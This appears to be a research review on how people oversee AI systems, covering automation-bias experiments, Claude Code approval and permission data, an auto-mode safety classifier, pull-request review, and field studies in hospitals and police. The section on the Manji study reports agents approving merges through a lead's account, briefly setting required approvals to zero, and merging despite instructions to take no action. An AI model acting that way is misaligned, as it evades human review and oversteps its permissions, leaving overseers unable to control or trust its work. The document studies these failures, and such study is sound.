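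The 13 participants were volunteers describing what they would do, and nobody varied their employers' instructions to test the effect. Still, their answers suggest that better detection of discrimination would not be enough, because a loan officer may notice that a recommendation disadvantages Italians and accept it anyway if she thinks the bank wants her to. The discriminatory systems were also slightly better at predicting who would perform well and who would repay, so an employer that rewards staff only for returns would be rewarding them for following those systems.

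Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organizations review overrides and give staff a way to justify them. But if staff have to justify only their overrides, they may become reluctant to override the system. One interviewee described such an arrangement, in which employees can depart from the system's assessment of a loan applicant if they have a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer. To avoid discouraging overrides, an employer could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff accepted the system's assessment.

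### Advice that confirms what people already think

People may also show *selective adherence*, following a system's advice when it matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes and discounting it when it doesn't. Gaudeul and colleagues trace the idea partly to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who ran three experiments in the Netherlands before AI agents were in wide use.

In the first experiment, members of the public saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the same teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The next experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when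 the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from the algorithm and the expert.

Selective adherence did not appear in the last experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants differ from the general public in other ways, and the study had no comparison group of officials who had not heard of the scandal.

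Later work supports part of the idea. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This pattern is broader than the one in the teacher experiment, since an officer's intuition may rest on experience as well as stereotypes. Officers who trust their own judgment can reject a faulty recommendation, but they can also reject a sound one that would have corrected their prejudice.

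The Joint Research Centre's results on selective adherence are mixed. The system that favored men influenced male professionals more than female ones, as selective adherence would predict. But the system that favored Germans influenced Italian professionals more than German ones, even though the Italians had shown no bias against Italians without it. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether AI support lets prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, by sorting out everything except the characteristic they care about. They found no consistent sign of this, and people's stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about as much with AI as without.

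If selective adherence also occurs when people review agents' work, an overseer would catch the errors that surprise her but approve those that match her expectations. A payables manager who already thinks a supplier is sloppy might accept an agent's finding that the supplier's invoice is a duplicate, but check the same finding carefully for a supplier she likes. A test with planted errors would reveal this only if some of the errors matched the reviewer's expectations.

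### Whether being answerable makes people check

Wiles and colleagues explain their result by responsibility. They cite Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 work on how people scrutinize information more closely when they expect others to evaluate their judgment. A manager expects to answer for a draft from a tool because it feels like her own work, as a spreadsheet does, whereas a draft from an employee feels like someone else's. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that staff at another interviewee's firm ask why Kevin, their AI agent, made a mistake. Nobody can discipline Kevin for it, however. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager keeps formal authority under the employee label, but real authority moves to whoever wrote the draft.

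This account fits the finding that managers checked less and asked for more help at the same time. If they had merely trusted ALEX-3 more, they should have wanted fewer second opinions. But the experiment did not vary how accountable anyone was. The AI-employee label changed both managers' sense of responsibility and their checking, so one change need not have caused the other. At firms with up to 1,000 employees, the label added almost 6 points to the AI's share of the responsibility, but managers reviewed just as accurately and asked for help just as often. This gives some reason to doubt that feeling less responsible made managers check less.

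Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, which found that people who go along with a biased algorithm do not necessarily feel guilty about it. The proposed explanation is obedience to authority, in which someone who carries out an instruction passes the responsibility to whoever gave it. Following the system could therefore ease an overseer's conscience, but this does not show that overseers follow it to protect themselves. They might follow it to save time and feel innocent afterwards.

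Making people answer for results may also do less than employers hope. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment were paid more for good choices, yet they still rejected advice that would have earned them money. The sums were only a few euros, and no group worked without the incentive, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a salary or a career. *Delegation and Verification under AI* gives a theoretical reason for the same doubt. In its model, an institution judges workers by outcomes, while the effort of checking falls on the workers themselves. A worker who is poor at verifying AI output may then rationally delegate too much and check too little, without any psychological bias. Very small differences in that ability can separate people who check from people who don't. Greater accountability would help workers who can check but don't bother, but would do little for those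 who cannot tell good output from bad.

Wiles recommends in HCAMag that every agent have a human owner responsible for its mistakes. The advice is sensible, but her experiment did not test it. A follow-up could keep the ALEX-3 label for everyone and randomly assign managers to explain to a superior any errors they let through, any changes they made to the draft, or nothing. If accountability makes people check, managers who must explain errors should catch more of them than managers who explain nothing. If people follow the system to protect themselves, managers who must explain changes should leave in errors they noticed.

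## Usage records on who approves, who decides and who sets permissions

People who work with coding agents approve almost every action that needs their approval. They make most of the decisions about what the agent should do and let it make most of the decisions about how to do it. Usage records are better evidence of this than experiments because they come from people doing their own work. Oversight also depends heavily on permission settings, which the user often did not choose.

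The largest records cover Claude Code and come from Anthropic, which has a stake in how people interpret the results. To protect users' privacy, its researchers have Claude, the company's AI model, read the conversations for them. Claude classifies each one, for example by who made a decision or whether the work succeeded, and the researchers publish the totals. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. Logs also cannot show what someone read before clicking "yes".

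### More automatic approval, but more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. At the time, the product asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

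Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise agents no less than beginners do, but they do it by letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. A developer who has watched an agent edit the wrong file a dozen times may well notice that mistake sooner than a beginner who reads every prompt. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits this conclusion. But in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone.

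The same figures are also consistent with users deferring more to the agent. Users who answer permission prompts can stop an action by refusing it. Once they turn the prompts off, they can only stop it by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if users pay less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some people may just be adjusting a cautious default to their taste. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session. Interrupting 9% of turns is also not much supervision, since each user message in a later Anthropic study, described below, set off about ten actions on average, which would mean roughly one interruption for every 110 actions.

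To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know how many unwanted actions the agent attempted and what share of them users stopped in time. If supervision is becoming better targeted, that share should hold steady or rise as the same people gain experience with similar tasks. If people are deferring, more unwanted changes should go through and be discovered later, when a colleague has to reverse them. Anthropic published no such measure, but it reports that between August and December 2025 its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent could explain both changes, so they are weak evidence on whether staff noticed the errors that remained.

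Anthropic sees only separate actions, not whole sessions, from agents that other companies build on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so people may be less involved in work that is harder to follow. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, although customers may have had people checking results where Anthropic couldn't see it.

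### Who decides what to do, and how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at decisions instead of approvals, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions settle the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished, while execution decisions settle details such as which files to edit and how to write the code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

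The percentages count decisions without weighing them, so they cannot establish who had real authority over the result. Suppose a clerk asks for a script that finds duplicate invoices. She defines a duplicate, and the agent decides how to compare the suppliers' names. If its method treats two similar names as one company, the script will hold back genuine invoices, even though she defined a duplicate correctly. The averages also hide a wide range. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

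Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she specifies the reconciliation rules and catches the case the script gets wrong. A session was a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate or higher expertise in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

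Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than the software group, perhaps because they are used to directing others or because they are more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

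These results suggest that a firm should choose overseers who know the work over people who can program. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who asks the agent to run the tests looks more expert and also produces evidence of success. The researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. Success also means only that the user got what she asked for. A session could count as a verified success even if she overlooked a security flaw in a program that passed its tests.

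### Reading a 97% approval rate

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suggested that many of them click through by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because a careful reviewer could have the same one. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are unwanted, a reviewer who reads everything and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. So does a reviewer who refuses 30 at random, but she will catch only about one of the unwanted requests. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were bad, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 1,053 testers, who let most of the dangerous commands through.

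Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do not approve plans automatically. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts the work, whereas a permission prompt may show one command from the middle of a long task. According to Anthropic's product documentation, users who reject a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. Many of the rejections are therefore probably requests for revisions, such as a different database, rather than attempts to stop the work. Approving a plan can also grant the agent more permission than approving a command, because one option lets it carry out the whole plan without routine prompts.

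Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. The share of prompts refused has since fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may be making fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

Standing permissions are a clearer sign of where control lies, because nobody reviews the individual actions they cover. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. These rules can be narrow, but many allow any Python command, and a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. These could be shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or shares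 of the people who wrote rules, in which case about a quarter of all users did. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure is weak evidence of oversight in those sessions, since users saw hardly any prompts.

Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, which relies on the automated classifier instead. This fits the result of the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. For example, flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would make it look safer.

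### Whoever sets the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code still asked for approval before every file write and shell command when auto mode was introduced as a preview on 24 March 2026. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Large customers on the Enterprise plan kept manual approval for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the Enterprise default in late September.

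That exception ended on 28 September, when auto mode became the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). Manual mode is still the default for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. A large company that had relied on the old default to enforce a policy that developers approve each command would have had to change a setting to keep enforcing it.

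Auto mode also gives the vendor some control over individual actions. Its classifier, a second AI model, judges whether an action goes beyond what the user authorized. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic wrote the rules for what counts as authorization, and they are the same for every customer. Under these rules, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete them all at once. Bovens and Zouridis found a similar shift of control to system designers in the Dutch student grants office. In auto mode, though, the designers restored some control that users had given up, because the mode sets aside users' broadest standing permissions.

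In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the company's agents had attempted in real sessions. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the sample is small and includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

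If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. Users therefore mainly see cases where the classifier has already blocked several actions. They may also get fewer questions from the agent because, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight.

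| Who | What they can set | Limits on their control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The starting mode where nobody has chosen one; the classifier and its fixed rules | Administrators can turn auto mode off |
| Administrator | The starting mode for the whole organization; whether anyone may use auto mode; actions that the agent may never take | A starting mode alone does not stop people from switching to another |
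| Whoever maintains a project's settings file | The starting mode for terminal sessions in that project | Cannot select auto mode or bypass permission checks this way |
| User | The mode for each session; personal rules on what to allow, block or ask about | Cannot use auto mode if an administrator has disabled it |

Anthropic also lets administrators list the code repositories, storage and internet domains that their organization trusts, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. An employee who never sees this list may not know where the agent can send files without asking her.

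*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February and connected it to the company's systems for customer records, support requests and data. At first, Garner relied on lists of approved commands that staff put together by hand. An administrator later made auto mode the default for everyone through managed settings, which apply to the whole organization. Employees can still bring the approval prompts back with a keyboard shortcut, but someone in sales may not know when to do so.

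Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, says that employees no longer have to watch their agents for hours. He bases his confidence on standard workflows and on telemetry, the automatic records of what the agents do. Those records could support good oversight after the agents have acted, but Vorwerck does not report who reads them or how many errors those readers find.

Users mainly keep manual approval for exceptions. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each step himself when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most. Their method depends on recognizing in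 advance which sessions are risky.

### Who reviews the code that agents write

Pull requests, like permission prompts, are a check on coding agents. On most software teams, an agent's finished work becomes a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code that other people can comment on, approve and merge. Many pull requests are public, so researchers outside the AI companies can study them.

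*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI, and 16% visibly involved a person. Someone may have read a change and merged it without leaving a comment, so the 16% may understate how often people looked.

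In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in similar shares of each, 30.1% and 30.8%, but they took part differently. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues counted even a brief "thanks" as human review, so the remaining comments were not all careful criticism. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

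Reviewing AI-generated code may take more work than reviewing code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or poorer code.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use "closed-loop AI review" to mean that AI agents both write and review a change. They stress that a person may have reviewed it too, since their data include only reviews by AI. People still appear to make the final decision to merge. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, found that with the more independent tools, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests but authorized fewer than 0.1% of the merges.

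That last figure depends on an accurate record of who acted, and agents can act through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compared GitHub's records with saved agent sessions at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a team of three. The company wanted someone other than the author to approve each change. Until late September 2026, administrators could skip this step, and 264 of 391 merges went ahead without prior approval from a second account. From 3 October, GitHub enforced the rule without interruption, and all 263 merges into the main code complied.

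One of the two engineers approved 192 of those merges, usually for work that Manji's agents had submitted. The other 71 had approvals only from Manji's account. Agents submitted all of those approvals, and GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, so one agent may have approved what another had written while the record showed two people.

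The engineers' approvals did not always mean that a person had read the code. One engineer used review agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and made the decision. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

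Manji's account could also change the approval rule, and the agents used it to do so. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. The saved sessions show that agents issued every such settings change Manji found. Written instructions gave little protection. Technical safeguards fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections to the agents, and an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests.

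The study covers one small company, and its author directed the agents and manages the engineers who answered the survey. But the findings are unflattering to the company, and most of the counts come from GitHub records. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the approval rules. Three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using the technical lead's account.

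## Field studies of earlier decision systems in hospitals, police forces and offices

Researchers who spend months alongside people at work can often see what logs leave out, such as what an approver knew and who prepared the case. The studies in this section mostly date from before 2025 and concern systems that score cases or recommend decisions, so they provide evidence about organizations but little about AI agents as a technology. In these workplaces, people kept control when they had the time and their own evidence to check the system's output. When the people in charge did not look at the evidence, control could pass to much more junior staff.

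### Three radiology departments

Lung, breast and children's radiologists at one American teaching hospital used similar AI tools in very different ways. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 of them for more than 500 hours over ten months and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. One tool marked possible lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. Another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and a third estimated a child's bone age from a hand x-ray. All three had good published accuracy but gave no reasons for their results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in every department the two usually differed.

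| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the radiologist could consult | CT images in thin slices, with adjustable angle and contrast; earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, medical history, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| Workload | Heavy, but radiologists spent extra time on the tool's results | Over 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each | Seven or eight cases a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
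| Usual response when the tool disagreed | Examined the marked spot, and regularly changed their opinion | Glanced at the marked spot and dismissed it | Looked at the same x-ray again and kept their opinion |

The lung radiologists checked the tool's results against the scan. They zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the neighboring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier images. When the tool marked three nodules that one radiologist had not noticed, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist was so used to this step that when the results failed to load, she messaged and then phoned the technician, and put the case aside while she waited.

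The breast radiologists knew from years of use that their tool also marked scars and harmless calcium deposits. They would not cancel a biopsy of something worrying just because the tool had not marked it. The children's radiologists used a textbook that showed one image for each year of age, but their tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, which they could neither confirm nor explain to a colleague. Developers can produce maps of which parts of the x-ray influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed that feature, which left the radiologists with less to check the tool against.

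To explain the differences between departments, Lebovitz and colleagues point to time pressure, the richness of the other evidence, and whether the tool could settle a doubt the radiologist really had. Rank and enthusiasm do not explain them, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools the same way and all three departments welcomed AI. The departments differed in all three factors at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most. But the breast radiologists had plenty of other evidence and almost no time to examine it, while more time would not have given the children's radiologists anything new to examine.

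Lebovitz and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop who doesn't question the tool is almost the same as having no human. This is true of someone who accepts results without reading them, but most of the unquestioning radiologists they describe ignored the tool and made the diagnosis entirely themselves. The hospital didn't get the second opinion it was paying for, but the doctors kept control. It is unknown whether patients suffered. One radiologist recalled a woman for more imaging because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. The tool may have been right, but only long-term follow-up could confirm it.

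### Nurses who carried the warnings

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses monitored an AI system's output but relied on physicians to act on it. The hospital built the system, Sepsis Watch, to estimate each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within the next four hours. The estimates were updated every hour, and nurses on the rapid response team followed them on a tablet from another part of the hospital. If the system rated a patient as high-risk, a nurse read the chart and phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat. The nurse then checked that the treatment went ahead.

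*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with seven physicians and eight nurses about Sepsis Watch, a system that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. The nurses thought the system was accurate. The physicians trusted it less, partly because they often already knew what it reported. One complained that whenever he ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, he would get a Sepsis Watch call an hour later reporting a high risk. The calls also came at random moments, and a physician busy with a resuscitation might not be reachable for an hour or two.

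A nurse who disagreed with a physician could do little about it. One told Sandhu that it would be hard to press for antibiotics because the physicians didn't work with the nurses or know who they were. Nurses could not cite the system's reasoning either. Dina Sarro, a nurse quoted in the magazine article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, had no good answer when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient as needing attention.

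The nurses found ways to be heard, such as opening each call with a detail from the chart to prove that they had looked at the patient's case themselves. Some waited to call until the record contained enough information for them to feel confident. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses also used what they knew about the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work", meaning the work of fitting a new system into an organization whose habits and hierarchies it has upset. They argue that hospitals tend to overlook this work and undervalue the people who do it.

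The physicians kept control of treatment because they outranked the nurses and had the patient in front of them. The nurses had some control over the physicians' attention, since they decided which warnings to pass on and how to word them. That could matter a good deal, because early treatment of sepsis saves lives. A warning could also change a physician's position even if it contained no new information. Early on, some physicians asked the nurses whether the calls had to do with lawsuits, because they feared a malpractice claim if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

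Much of this evidence comes from people close to the project. Elish (2018) describes her research as part of an ongoing collaboration with the team that built the tool, and she co-wrote the developers' paper, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). Department leaders invited Sandhu's 15 interviewees, four of whom had helped design the program. These ties would tend to make the accounts too favorable, so the physicians' complaints are probably the most reliable part.

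Senior staff can also pass a warning down to subordinates, who find it harder to resist. *AI enters the exam room*, a 2026 Scientific American article rather than a field study, describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. He was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told him to start intravenous fluids at once. The patient was on dialysis, according to the AI Incident Database, so extra fluid could have been dangerous, and a clinician stepped in. Hart would have had to defy a colleague to override the system, whereas at Duke a flag became a suggestion to a superior.

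### From passing on predictions to replacing them

Unlike the Duke nurses, who never gained much say over treatment, a group of Dutch police staff in a similar position ended up deciding what their managers heard. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork at the Dutch police, and *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives a fuller account of the same case. Waardenburg spent 565 hours with the intelligence officers at one city station, helped with their searches and sat in on 47 management meetings.

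The police had built a Crime Anticipation System, which predicted a week ahead where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were most likely. Its data scientists worked in another building. The local managers who decided where to send patrols did not want to deal with the software, so the intelligence officers had to explain its predictions. These officers were low-status back-office staff who until then had mainly looked things up in databases for other people.

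At first the officers just passed the predictions on. Each week an officer selected time slots from a menu 168 times and typed the results into a long list, which the managers found too vague to use. The officers then tried to learn why the system marked one street and not another. The data scientists gave them the list of variables but could not say which ones had produced a given prediction. The officers also reported what looked like mistakes, but this had no effect. For example, if a family had been out from eight until six, the burglary report gave that whole period, but the officers worked out that the system counted only the start of it, which would make burglaries seem to cluster in the morning. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method.

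The intelligence officers had more success with the managers, who told them to be brief and concrete. The officers cut the weekly predictions from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details from police files, such as poor locks, a nearby hostel for former prisoners, or the name and photograph of a likely suspect. Burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, though Waardenburg notes that burglars may have moved on to other crimes. The managers also gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings.

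By the end of the fieldwork, the officers had largely stopped using the predictions. They had asked the local IT desk for a spreadsheet tool that sorted past crimes in ways they could follow, and they based their advice on that. They showed the managers a single slide with a recommendation and no source. The head of the intelligence department told his staff to keep the choice of tools from the managers. The managers looked at their phones during the explanations and then usually sent patrols where the slide suggested. Neither they nor the data scientists knew that the officers had replaced the system's predictions with their own.

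Nobody tested whether the officers' advice was better. The officers had probably found a real flaw in the time predictions, but they also removed burglary predictions for areas with no burglaries the week before, and those may have been the only predictions from which the police could learn something new. The system's developers had left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. At the managers' request, the officers put suspects' names back in, so a local station removed a safeguard that national headquarters had built into the software.

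### How an intermediary gains control

The managers at the Dutch station kept their right to decide where patrols went, but they gradually lost any knowledge of how the options reached them.

The intelligence officers' influence began with a task that nobody else wanted. Waardenburg cites a study by Kellogg of a hospital reform in which low-status staff likewise took on work that doctors and lawyers considered outside their field. When a list is too long to read, whoever prepares it has to choose what to pass on, so this seemingly clerical work determines what the person in charge will consider. The officers then learned what the managers liked to hear, while the managers learned nothing about the system. Each accepted recommendation made the next one easier to accept. Once the managers saw only the slide, they could not have told a prediction from an officer's hunch. In Aghion and Tirole's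 terms, the managers kept formal authority and the officers acquired real authority, but here the managers were also mistaken about whose advice they were taking.

The Duke nurses also filtered a system's output for people who outranked them. They had much less control than the intelligence officers because the physicians could also get information from the patient and cared enough about the answer to argue. The police managers could have asked for the numbers behind a slide, but they didn't want them. An intermediary therefore gains this kind of control only if the people above her depend on what she brings them and she has something of her own to bring. The intelligence officers had the police databases, which they could search more easily than the managers could.

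The case comes from one station with about 15 intelligence staff. But at regional and national gatherings, Waardenburg heard officers from other stations agree that they needed to replace the predictions, so the practice was probably not unique to this station. The three groups in this organization also rarely met. Managers who spent an afternoon each month with the data scientists might have noticed the practice much sooner.

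An auditor who relied on documents would have badly misread this station. The documents would show a national prediction system, a trained team to interpret it and managers who acted on the result. An executive could be misled in the same way about an AI agent's work, whether an employee summarizes it or the agent does. The executive could check by occasionally comparing the summary with the original material.

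### Checks and workarounds in banks and courts

Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, studied investment bankers who validated analytical tools they did not understand. A banker acting in good faith might confirm that the right figures went into a valuation and that the result looks plausible, but be unable to tell that the tool makes an assumption unsuited to the company.

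The lung radiologists did not understand how their tool worked either, but they could question its results because each one pointed to a spot on a scan that they knew how to read. Being able to check a particular result against the case may matter more to an overseer than knowing how the system works. This is encouraging for organizations that use AI agents, since few of their staff will ever understand the underlying model, but less so when the output is a single figure or a finished judgment with nothing in it that a person could look up.

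People who distrust a system can also avoid it. *Algorithms in Practice* (Christin, 2017) compared criminal courts, where software scored defendants' risk of reoffending, with online newsrooms, where software tracked how many people read each article. In both, Christin found a gap between what the software was meant to change and what people did, which she calls decoupling. Staff dragged their feet, criticized the tools openly or gamed them. In a court, for example, an official can adjust the information entered into a risk assessment until it gives the score they had in mind. Research by Azad and King, cited by Waardenburg, describes pharmacists who developed workarounds that eventually let them do without a dispensing system altogether.

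Gaming is especially hard to detect from records. An official who enters the facts honestly and then rejects the score leaves a record of the override, while one who adjusts the facts appears to agree with the system every time. A court could therefore report an override rate of zero whether its staff decided every case themselves by adjusting the facts or signed whatever the software proposed. To tell these apart, someone would have to compare the inputs with the case files or check whether scores cluster just above or below a threshold.

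In the courts, the people who entered the data and the people who were free to ignore the result had control, and both groups could include front-line staff. This protected defendants from a bad score only if the staff's judgment was better than the score, which this kind of observation cannot establish. An official who lowers a score may be correcting an unfair assessment or favoring someone he likes.

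### Whether overrides improve decisions

Two quantitative studies looked at what happened when people overrode a system in real work, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports the county should investigate, with the help of a risk score that software calculates from public records. For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the software, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

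The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, so they had grounds for doubting a score that didn't fit. The lung radiologists were in a similar position. The study provides better evidence than most experiments because the errors and the families were real. An important limitation is that it counts a score as wrong only if it differed from what the software would have produced with correct inputs. The screeners may have been much worse at noticing cases where the software worked as intended but still misjudged the risk to a child.

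Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers made worse hires when they overrode a hiring test. They studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. New hires stayed about 15% longer after the firms adopted the test. Among managers choosing from similar pools of applicants, those who more often overrode the ratings hired people who left sooner.

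If those managers had been using valuable private knowledge, their hires should have stayed longer than the test predicted. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many of the overrides reflected bias or mistakes. Length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager might reasonably prefer a fast worker who leaves after a year to a slow one who stays for three. But turnover was expensive for these firms, and they had bought the test to reduce it.

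The settings differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Screeners had facts about the case that bore directly on the score, while hiring managers may have had little more than an impression from an interview. The researchers also asked different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people override more often when the system is wrong, while Hoffman and colleagues asked whether people who override more get better results overall. The answer can be yes to the first question and no to the second.

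Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. A reviewer overrides six of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones. She is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, so she can tell the difference. Yet she corrects six decisions and spoils nine, so the number of right decisions falls from 90 to 87. If a weaker system were right 70 times in 100 and she overrode it at the same rates, she would correct 18 decisions and spoil seven, and the total would rise from 70 to 81.

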